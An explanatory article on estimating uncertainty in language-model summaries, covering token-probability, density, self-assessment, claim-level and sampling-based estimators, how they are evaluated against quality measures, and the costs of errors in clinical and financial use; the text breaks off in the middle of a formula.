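# Uncertainty Estimation for Language Model Summaries and How to Test It

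## What an uncertainty score for a summary is meant to do

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with how far to trust a particular model output. In text summarisation, a procedure called an estimator computes a number, the uncertainty score, for each summary that a language model writes. A higher score means that the summary is more likely to be bad. An organisation that produces more summaries than its staff can check may use the scores to choose which ones to check.

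### How a language model writes a summary

Summarisation shortens a document while keeping the most important information. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes extractive systems, which copy passages from the document, from abstractive systems, which paraphrase it in new sentences. Paraphrasing makes abstractive summaries more readable, but it can also introduce statements that the document does not support.

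A language model builds its summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the document and the tokens written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the summary ends. The probability of a whole summary y of n tokens, given the document x, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

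P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that a false claim near the start can lead to more false claims later, because each step depends on the earlier ones. White-box estimators use these probabilities or other internal states of the model, while black-box estimators need only the finished text.

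Most documents allow many good summaries. Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had used. In an average article of 16.6 sentences, 5.4 were marked by at least one person, but only 0.63 by three or more and 0.03 by all five. When the instructions asked for a summary that answered three set questions, the number marked by three or more people rose to 1.39, so some of the disagreement arose because the original instructions didn't specify what the reader wanted to know. Summaries can also express the same content in different words. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was pursued by the kitty". A reference summary, the human-written one that comes with a dataset, is therefore one acceptable answer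 among many, and a model may be right to spread its probability over several different summaries.

### Four dimensions of quality

"Bad" can mean several things. For *SummEval*, a collection of human ratings of machine-written news summaries, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people score each summary from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency, and He and colleagues sort their quality measures under the same four headings. An invented notice shows how they differ:

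> The Harwick ferry stopped running on Monday after an inspector found a crack in its hull. The operator expects repairs to take two weeks. Until then a free bus will carry passengers over the bridge. The ferry entered service in 1987 and has a green funnel.

A good summary would read, "The Harwick ferry is out of service for about two weeks because of a cracked hull. A free bus replaces it." Each summary below fails mainly on one dimension.

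| Dimension | What it requires | A summary that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The important content of the document, without padding or repetition | "The Harwick ferry has a green funnel and entered service in 1987." |
| Consistency | Only statements that the document supports | "The Harwick ferry is out of service for about two months because of a cracked hull. A free bus replaces it." |
| Coherence | Sentences that build on one another | "A free bus replaces it. Two weeks is the estimate. There is a crack in the hull of the Harwick ferry." |
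| Fluency | Well-formed individual sentences | "Harwick ferry ferry out of service two week because crack hull. Free bus replace." |

A summary that meets the consistency requirement is called faithful. The unfaithful summary in the table differs from the faithful one by a single word, and a reader could not detect the error from its style.

Real summaries can also score high on one dimension and low on another. Fabbri and colleagues print several machine-written accounts of a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One of them ends a sentence with "camera camera camera", and three expert raters gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Another reads smoothly but muddles the facts, and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave the two similar consistency scores, averaging 3.2 and 3.4. Even people who have the definitions in front of them find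 it hard to keep the dimensions separate. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports agreement close to zero when annotators rated all four dimensions, and it kept only coherence and consistency.

### What the score is not

He et al. define an uncertainty score as reflecting how likely a summary is to be of low quality. That is the aim, but an estimator has to work mostly from the model's behaviour, such as how much probability it gave to its own words or how much its summaries differ when it writes several. Whether these signals track quality has to be tested, and three common misreadings come from assuming that they do.

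One way to read the score is as a fact check, which tests whether the document supports each statement in the summary. Vashurin and colleagues favour uncertainty scores over fact-checkers, arguing that fact-checkers address a narrow problem and usually need outside sources of knowledge, which are incomplete. This argument is weaker for summaries, because the source document is always available. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of score with human ratings of summaries, using Kendall's tau. Tau measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. On news articles like those the model was trained on, an automatic check of the summary against the document reached 0.337. Perplexity, which rises as the average probability of the words falls, reached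 0.256.

A model can also put nearly all its probability on a false statement. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the surrounding prompt, for example into a child's plea for help with a school project, until some answers were wrong. For each of three certainty measures, they found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side, and many right answers fell on the uncertain side. These results show that confident errors need not be rare, but the percentages do not carry over to summaries, because the questions tested general knowledge and the prompts were picked to provoke errors.

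The opposite case is a model that is unsure only about wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". No answer has a probability above 0.5, but the two that mean Paris add up to 0.9. The wording of a summary several sentences long can vary far more than that of a one-word answer without changing the meaning.

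Readers may also mistake the score for a prediction of overall quality. A summary can leave out the main point and still consist entirely of words that the model found easy to predict. An estimator that uses only the probabilities of the written words has no data on what is missing. The score can also be less reliable on unfamiliar documents. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the agreement between perplexity and human ratings fell from 0.256 on familiar news to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Their model, trained on BBC articles, sometimes summarized CNN stories as "All images are copyrighted", and its perplexity was generally lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones.

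Some estimators give every summary of the same document the same score, because they measure the spread of possible outputs for one input. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) calls this spread uncertainty and distinguishes it from confidence in a particular output. A score for spread can be used to identify difficult documents, but not to choose between a good and a bad summary of the same document. In the paper's question-answering tests, confidence was a better predictor than uncertainty of whether a given answer was right.

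An uncertainty score of 0.2 need not mean a 20% chance that the summary is bad. Many raw scores have no upper limit, and Vashurin and colleagues describe them as good for ranking outputs but confusing to an end user. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed quality, is a separate property from ranking. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) illustrate the difference in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with a constant predictor, which gives every output the same score. If 200 of 1,000 summaries are bad, an estimator that gives all 1,000 a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which to read. An estimator that gave 0.90 to every good summary and 0.95 to every bad one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

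### The intended use, and what mistakes cost

The intended use has changed little since *Should We Trust This Summary?* (Gidiotis and Tsoumakas, 2021) proposed filtering out summaries with high uncertainty. Ren and colleagues call this selective generation, where the system delivers summaries with low uncertainty scores and withholds the rest. Vashurin and colleagues suggest sending uncertain outputs to a human operator, and name healthcare as a field where errors are serious enough to justify it. He and colleagues add finance, where a wrong summary of a financial report can lead to a decision that loses money.

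In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on machine-written summaries of patient records. Most of the feedback was favourable, but one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on reports of operations to remove clots from brain arteries and found unsupported content at rates of 23–25%, very often the wrong side of the body. It suggests giving each statement a confidence score and flagging or suppressing those that fall below a threshold. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found inaccuracies in the clinicians' summaries as well as in the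 AI's.

Selective generation can go wrong in two ways. A bad summary with a low score passes unread, and the patient or investor bears the consequences. A good summary with a high score takes up a reader's time, and if this happens often, the scheme saves nothing. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 summaries, 100 of them bad, and its staff can read 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 of the bad ones. If an estimator places 50 of the bad ones among the 200, they will find those 50 and also read 150 good summaries. The other 50 bad summaries go out among the 800 that nobody reads, so 6.25% of the unread summaries are bad, compared with 10% if there were no review. The estimator reduces the error rate, but not by enough to justify trusting the unread summaries.

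How much reading is worthwhile depends on the effort of reading a summary relative to the harm of letting a bad one through. Let R be that effort and C that harm, measured in the same units, and let p be the probability that a given summary is bad. If the reader always spots the fault, reading is worthwhile whenever p × C > R, or p > R/C. If reading takes three minutes and the harm is equivalent to five hours of work, the threshold is 1%. So the higher the stakes, the smaller the share of summaries that can safely go unread, unless the estimator is very good at recognising the sound ones. Estimates of C vary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* judged the potential for harm from individual errors low on average, while *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* warns that a single invented or inaccurate statement could have significant consequences.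 Both can be true, since the average may be low even if a few errors are grave.

In the chart review study, physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends an uncertainty score as a safety gate against invented facts, but such a gate may do little about omissions.

### The three parts of an evaluation

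Researchers test an estimator with three components, which He and colleagues show in a diagram. The estimator gives each test summary an uncertainty score. A quality measure grades the same summary, and the grade may come from a comparison with the reference summary, from a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) or from a person. A comparison statistic, such as the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) or AUROC, then measures how well high uncertainty lines up with low quality. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, describe this procedure as a rank correlation between uncertainty and some indicator of risk. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) still describes predicting correctness as the usual test.

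The procedure is indirect because no dataset records how uncertain a language model should have been about a given output. As Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, "uncertainty has no direct ground truth." A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, can check how often it rains after such forecasts. Uncertainty estimators also disagree with each other. When Chen and colleagues took the 10% of items that each of three estimators rated most uncertain on a question-answering dataset, any two lists shared only 8% to 22% of their items. The estimators alone can't show which list is right, so the test has to use output quality in place of the missing labels.

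For summarisation, researchers disagree about what should stand in for correctness. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly because, without expensive human evaluation, correctness is easier to establish for answers than for summaries. Four invented summaries illustrate the problem. Summary A is a faithful paraphrase that shares few words with the reference summary, and summary D repeats most of the reference but gets a crucial figure wrong.

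| Summary | Uncertainty score | Overlap with the reference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Four summaries make six pairs. The more uncertain summary has the worse overlap score in all six, so the estimator looks perfect by that measure. But the same uncertainty scores identify the less faithful summary in only one pair (B and C), and a reviewer who followed them would read A first and accept D.

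He and colleagues found such reversals in real data. They had the language model Llama 2 summarise emails and used one minus the probability of the whole summary as the uncertainty score. Against ROUGE-L, which rewards long word sequences shared with the reference, the estimator had a PRR of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. Against SummaC, an automatic measure of factual consistency, it had a PRR of −0.13. The experiment was run only once, so the exact values are weak evidence, but the sign also varied across the study's 31 quality measures, with the same scores doing better than chance on 11 and worse than chance on 20.

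## Scoring a single summary

The estimators in this section need only one finished summary, as does the one in the email test, which is one minus the probability of the whole summary. Some use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, some measure how far a document is from familiar ones, and some ask the model to assess its own work. They take less compute than generating several summaries and comparing them, but each misses a particular kind of error.

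### Token probabilities

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, so that the sequence probability is the product of all the pᵢ. Software usually works with its negative logarithm, because a product of many fractions soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

Negative log-probability = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

This ranks summaries in the same order as one minus the sequence probability. It costs almost nothing, since the model has already computed the pᵢ while writing. The trouble is that every extra token raises the score. Ten tokens at a probability of 0.9 give a negative log-probability of 1.05 and thirty give 3.16, though the model was equally sure of every word. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens:

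Perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

It is 1.11 for both summaries. Which formula looks better in a test can therefore depend on how the summaries vary in length.

Averaging can hide one doubtful token among many confident ones. If a thirty-token summary has 29 tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.1, its perplexity is 1.09, so it ranks as safer than the summary with 0.9 throughout. If the doubtful token is "months" in "out of service for about two months", a reader relying on the score would have no reason to check that word.

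Both formulas also ignore the words that the model considered and did not write. Entropy takes them into account. At position i it is

Hᵢ = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and mean token entropy is the average of Hᵢ over the summary. If the chosen token had a probability of 0.5 and a single rival had the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty rivals had 0.01 each, it is 2.65, although pᵢ is the same.

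Some evidence suggests that entropy rises where errors begin. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) tested two summarisation models on 500 reference summaries of BBC articles in which annotators had marked the words that the article did not support. For BART, the stronger model, average entropy was 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words. For the other model, the averages were 4.20 and 3.69. A reviewer can't tell from these averages how many errors a given threshold would catch. The summaries were also written by people, and a model's entropy may behave differently on its own text.

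Entropy has no access to meaning. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, point out that a model torn between "big" and "small" can have exactly the same probabilities as one torn between "big" and "huge". Only the first hesitation is about a fact. They trained a detector that also receives the identities of the candidate tokens, and its average AUROC on three question-answering datasets was 79.09%, compared with 72.09% for a detector that had only the probabilities. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guesswork.)

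A more serious weakness is that each pᵢ takes the preceding words as given, including any that are wrong. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, asked the model Gemma 7b which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. It began its answer with "Spanish". That first token had a low probability, but the rest of the wrong answer followed with high ones, and the overall score was misleadingly reassuring. Their remedy starts from the rule of total probability:

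P(now right) = P(now right | before right) × P(before right) + P(now right | before wrong) × P(before wrong)

If the earlier step has a 0.4 chance of being right, and the current step has a 0.95 chance when the earlier step is right and a 0.1 chance when it is wrong, the current step has a 0.44 chance overall. The language model's output probability corresponds roughly to the 0.95. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a small regression model to estimate the missing term from attention weights, which record how strongly the network drew on the previous token. This adds little running time but requires training examples and access to the network's internals.

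Words can also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the document. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares pᵢ with qᵢ, the probability of the same token when the model does not see the document:

PMI score = (1/n) × Σ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If "weeks" has a probability of 0.9 with the article and 0.3 without it, the term is −1.10, which lowers the uncertainty score. A stock phrase that is equally likely either way contributes 0. In principle, PMI should penalise a summary like "All images are copyrighted", which perplexity can rate as safe. But it also penalises harmless connecting words, and it gives an excellent score to the ferry's green funnel because the model would be very unlikely to predict that detail without the article. PMI requires a second pass over the summary without the article.

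Conditional PMI applies the comparison only where entropy reaches a threshold τ:

Conditional PMI score = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ + (λ/n) × Σ log qᵢ, with the second sum restricted to positions where Hᵢ ≥ τ

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. At all other positions, the formula is the logarithm of perplexity. Van der Poel and colleagues originally used the method to steer a model away from unsupported words during writing, and they trained a separate language model to supply qᵢ. The method therefore takes more memory than plain PMI, and it also requires tuning λ and τ. Their results suggest that it would detect the start of an error better than the rest of it. With BART, the correction reduced the average token score by 0.13 at the first unsupported word, but by only 0.07 at both later unsupported words and supported words.

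### Distance from the training data

Density methods ask whether the document or summary resembles those the model knows. While processing a text, the network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Averaging these gives one vector h for the text. The researcher does the same for a sample of training texts and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is

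MD = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training texts vary more. If two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 4 and 1, a text two units from the mean along the first has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, and a text two units from the mean along the second has a distance of 2²/1 = 4.

Robust density estimation uses the same distance, but compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions and estimates Σ in a way that limits the influence of outliers. Ren and colleagues introduced another variant for summarisation, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes the text's distance to the training data and subtracts its distance to a broad collection of web pages. A positive result means the text looks more like the general web than like the training data.

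Once someone has fitted μ and Σ, scoring a new text takes little computation. Fitting them requires hidden states and sample texts. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 texts, while He and colleagues used 1,000. Outsiders rarely have a general-purpose language model's training data, so Vashurin and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 examples from the training portion of each test dataset. A large distance then means that the document differs from that sample, but the model may still have seen plenty of similar text elsewhere.

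Ren and colleagues tested whether these scores could distinguish the kind of BBC articles their summariser was trained on from other material. The relative distance of the summary reached an AUROC of 0.998 on chat dialogues and 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where perplexity had been misleading. Within the BBC articles, though, the distances were almost unrelated to human ratings of the summaries. Kendall's tau was 0.053 for the summary's distance and 0.015 for the document's, both far below the figure for perplexity.

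When Ren and colleagues pooled the BBC articles with three other datasets, the correlation for the summary's distance rose to 0.385, ahead of perplexity at 0.300. The unfamiliar datasets had both larger distances and worse summaries, so a score that distinguishes the datasets also predicts some of the difference in quality. For an organisation whose documents all come from one source, the correlation of 0.053 on the BBC articles alone is more relevant. Adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance gave 0.415 on the pooled data and 0.250 on the BBC articles, so combining them improved the correlation on mixed material and lowered it very little on familiar documents.

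Distance probably misses faulty summaries of ordinary documents for two reasons. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library of estimators, notes that density methods capture only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data, so they may overlook familiar documents that are ambiguous. The second reason is averaging. Changing "weeks" to "months" alters one token, which barely changes the mean of fifty hidden states. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that averaged vectors may be useless here, and instead calculates a distance for each token before combining the results.

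### Asking the model about its own work

P(True) takes the form of a follow-up question. The software shows the model its own output, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the answer "True":

P(True) score = 1 − P("True" | document, summary, question)

According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, this roughly doubles the generation time. If the provider reports no probabilities, the software can ask the question several times and use the share of answers that are "True". For summaries, the question also has to specify whether it is about faithfulness, coverage or overall quality.

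Stated confidence is even simpler. The model gives a number or a phrase such as "very likely" when prompted, either along with the summary or in a second turn. This works with any model that follows instructions.

Small models do poorly at both. Vashurin and colleagues tested models with 7 and 12 billion parameters on question answering and found that P(True) was mostly no better than random. They suggest that such models may be too small to recognise gaps in their knowledge. In later work, again mostly on question answering, P(True) does better as a ranking than as a probability. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, finds that it ranks correct answers well. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), P(True) cut a measure of overconfident wrong answers from 88.5 to 39.7, but the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy,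 fell only from 0.357 to 0.340. Training a model to state its confidence reduced the calibration error to 0.036.

Without such training, stated confidence varies widely between models. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical tasks with missing information. A Llama model's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while its token probabilities implied 0.28. Near-certainty is hard to justify when necessary information is missing, though the gap alone does not show which figure is more accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.067 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another, even within the same year.

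There is little evidence on summaries by current models. The closest is in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), which tested 16 models on judging summaries from the SummEval collection and ten on checking texts, including news summaries, for faithfulness. Each model gave a verdict of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao also warned the model in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these additions reduced the calibration error on the faithfulness tasks from 8.9% to 3.8%. The longer prompt made older models less accurate but not newer ones. On recent GPT models, stated confidence was also more reliable than a score derived from token probabilities when the quality being judged was subjective.

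These results make stated confidence look more promising than it did before, but the models were judging text written by other systems. A model that misread a document while summarising it may misread it again when checking the summary. Hsiao's experiment can't rule this out, so anyone who plans to use self-assessment should test it on summaries the model wrote itself.

### Scoring individual claims

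A longer summary has more sentences that could be false. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) had GPT-4 check long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B sentence by sentence, and found them between 79% and 87% faithful. If 85% of sentences are faithful, a ten-sentence summary contains 1.5 unfaithful ones on average.

A single score for a summary cannot show where its errors are likely to be. Suppose that one summary makes ten claims, each with a 0.94 chance of being right. Another makes nine claims with a 0.99 chance and one with a 0.5 chance. Both average 0.94, but a reviewer could deal with most of the risk in the second by checking one claim. The average also understates the risk that a summary contains at least one error. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is 54% for the first summary and 46% for the second.

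Claim-level scoring splits the summary into short statements and records which tokens express each one. The software then computes sequence probability, perplexity, entropy and PMI as before, but only over each claim's tokens. For P(True) and stated confidence, it asks about each claim separately. One prompt in *SeSE* (2025) offers seven phrases for each claim, from "certainly false" to "certainly true", and the answer is converted to a percentage. *LoVeC* (2025) avoids the extra questions by training models to write a confidence number beside each statement as they generate the text.

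Claim-conditioned probability was designed for single claims, and it addresses the problem of "big", "small" and "huge". At each position the software takes the model's likeliest alternative tokens and puts each into the claim in place of the original. A second model, trained for natural language inference, then decides whether the new version agrees with the original, contradicts it or does neither. For token i,

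CCPᵢ = (total probability of agreeing alternatives) / (total probability of agreeing and contradicting alternatives),

where the original token counts as agreeing. The uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of the CCPᵢ.

In "The ferry service has stopped", the probabilities at the last word might be 0.40 for "stopped", 0.35 for "ceased", 0.15 for "resumed" and 0.10 for "now". "Ceased" agrees with "stopped" and "resumed" contradicts it, while "now" is excluded because it starts a different statement. The score is the total probability of "stopped" and "ceased" divided by the total for all three remaining words, which is 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. In "Repairs will take two weeks", the probabilities might be 0.40 for "weeks", 0.50 for "months", which contradicts it, and 0.10 for an irrelevant word. The score is then 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. Sequence probability would not distinguish these two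 cases, because the written word has a probability of 0.40 in both.

Vashurin and colleagues tested claim-level estimators on biographies of 100 people, with GPT-4 labelling each claim as supported or not. For English texts by Mistral 7B, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.74, sequence probability 0.65, P(True) 0.62 and PMI 0.44. Across the other models and languages, claim-conditioned probability ranged from 0.61 to 0.73. It was best or joint best in every case, but many false claims still get lower uncertainty scores than true ones. It cannot detect an error when the model gave nearly all its probability to the wrong word, because it has no serious alternatives to compare. The models also wrote the biographies from memory, whereas a summariser works from a source text.

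This difference affects which estimator to use. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studied answers based on retrieved documents, and used different estimators for claims that the documents supported and claims that they did not. For unsupported claims, methods that draw on the model's own knowledge predicted truth best. In a summary, an unsupported claim is an error even if it is true, so an estimator that relies on the model's knowledge may assign high confidence to well-known facts that a reviewer would want to remove.

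### When the provider withholds probabilities

Commercial providers return different information along with the text, which often determines the choice of estimator. Each row below adds to the options in the rows above it.

| What the user can obtain | Estimators that become possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence; P(True) by repeated questions |
| Probabilities of the written tokens | Sequence probability; perplexity |
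| Probabilities of the likeliest alternatives | P(True) from one question; approximate entropy; claim-conditioned probability |
| Probabilities for any text the user submits | PMI; conditional PMI |
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis distance; robust density estimation |

Models with downloadable weights offer everything in the table. Hsiao reports that, among proprietary models, Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. GPT models still returned them through GPT-5.4, the newest in the study.

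Whether an OpenAI model returns token probabilities can depend on its settings. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which refers to models that work through a problem before answering. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got probabilities from both models after setting the reasoning effort to "none", but lost them again when requiring the output to follow a fixed data format. OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-6.1 models lists "none" as an option for Terra but not for Sol. If the old restriction still applies, Sol cannot return token probabilities at all. Since providers change these rules between versions, the safest check is a trial request with the exact model and settings to be used.

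Users who receive only text from a closed model can have an open model compute probabilities for the summary. Vashurin and colleagues object to this practice in evaluations because the open model might never have produced that text, and its probabilities reflect which text it is itself likely to produce. The resulting score may still be a useful warning sign, but it is a different estimator and needs its own test. Users can also ask the closed model to assess its own summary, or generate several summaries and compare them. Most of the black-box methods that *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists in its survey compare several outputs.

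## Scoring by comparing several summaries or several models

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so it can produce different summaries of the same document. Some differ only in wording or choice of details, while others contradict each other. The estimators in this section turn the amount of disagreement into an uncertainty score.

The temperature setting controls how much the samples vary. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so every sample is the same. It picks unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, tested an estimator on short answers and found that it performed worse at 0.5 and 2.0 than at temperatures in between. At low temperatures, it gained little from more than about ten samples.

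### Measuring agreement among samples

Vashurin and colleagues describe several estimators that generate K summaries, give each pair a similarity sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, and reduce the K × K table of similarities to one number.

Lexical similarity averages the word overlap over all pairs of summaries, and a low average means high uncertainty. Jaccard similarity, one measure of overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. "The ferry is out of service for two weeks" and the same sentence with "months" in place of "weeks" share eight words out of ten, so their similarity is 0.80. "Repairs have halted the ferry for a fortnight" is consistent with the first sentence but shares only three words out of fourteen with it, a similarity of 0.21.

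Other measures try to compare meaning. A natural language inference model estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the software compares the lists. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested both kinds on answers to questions. A general embedding model still gave two versions of a correct answer an average similarity of 0.91 when only the key fact had been changed in one of them. The inference model gave only 0.29 to two correct answers that differed greatly in length. Hoche and colleagues then trained an embedding model to recognise answers that state the same fact, which raised the average AUROC from 0.68 for the strongest existing method to 0.76. Their training method assumes that all correct answers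 to a question mean the same thing, which is not true of summaries, so the improvement may not carry over.

Once the table of similarities is complete, several statistics can summarise it:

- **Number of semantic sets** groups summaries with the same meaning and counts the groups.
- **The degree matrix** records, for each summary, the sum of its similarities to all K summaries, including itself. The uncertainty score is one minus the average of all K² similarities.
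- **The sum of Laplacian eigenvalues** is a continuous version of the number of sets. Let S be the table of similarities, D the degree matrix and I the identity matrix. The graph Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), and the score is Σ max(0, 1 − λ) over its eigenvalues λ. For two summaries with similarity s, this works out as 2/(1 + s), which is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.33 if s is 0.5.
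- **Eccentricity** uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, so that similar summaries lie close together, and measures how far the summaries are from their common centre.

Suppose three of five summaries give two weeks as the time the ferry will be out of service, one gives two months and one gives two days. If similarity is 1 between summaries that give the same time and 0 otherwise, the middle column below shows the scores.

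| Score | All five agree | Groups of 3, 1 and 1 | All five differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Degree matrix | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Sum of Laplacian eigenvalues | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eccentricity | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.95 | 1.61 |

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how evenly the samples are spread over different meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a version that needs only text. Two samples belong to the same cluster if an inference model gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. The share of samples in a cluster then serves as the probability of that meaning:

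Semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C), summed over the clusters C

For clusters of three, one and one, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the terms are 0.31, 0.32 and 0.32, which sum to an entropy of 0.95 nats. The score doesn't depend on which cluster is right, so it would still be 0.95 if the three summaries that agree had said "two months".

Kuhn and colleagues originally added up the model's probabilities for the samples in each cluster. If the clusters in the example had 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the total probability, the entropy would be 0.64. This version can distinguish cases with the same counts, but it needs token probabilities.

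Five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. Their cluster sizes have seven possible combinations, so the version based on counts can take only seven values and many summaries will tie. Five samples may also miss rare errors. If a model writes "two months" 10% of the time and "two weeks" otherwise, all five samples will contain "two weeks" in 59% of cases, giving an entropy of zero. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that the estimate is too low on average, with an error roughly proportional to one over the number of samples. Scores based on different numbers of samples are therefore not directly comparable.

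The clustering can also go wrong. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the usual procedure adds a sample to a cluster if it matches one member, without checking the others. One mistaken match can then group samples with different meanings, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that this may make the uncertainty look lower than it is.

### When every summary forms its own cluster

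Summaries tend to cause the opposite problem, where entropy is high even though every sample is faithful. Suppose five faithful summaries of the ferry notice all report the two-week suspension, and each adds a different detail (the cracked hull, the free bus, the Monday start, the year 1987 or the green funnel). No summary entails any other, so each forms its own cluster and the entropy is log 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five samples. Five summaries that give five different durations also score 1.61. At least four of those must be wrong, but a reviewer could not use the score to distinguish them from the faithful set.

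*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that two responses need not entail each other if both contain the relevant information and one merely adds more. A question determines what is relevant in its answer, but a request for a summary usually doesn't specify what is relevant.

The problem gets worse as texts get longer. Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of a model's answers and the number of clusters, even though the answers in their question-answering tests averaged only about four words. If every sample forms its own cluster, the count-based version of semantic entropy is constant. The probability-based version still varies, but it becomes the entropy of the individual texts and ignores meaning. This seems to happen with short summaries of BBC articles. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025)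 tested three models on them in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, and the PRR of semantic entropy stayed within 0.005 of that of ordinary sequence entropy.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid clusters altogether. Their estimator, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, is

SNNE = −(1/K) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ),

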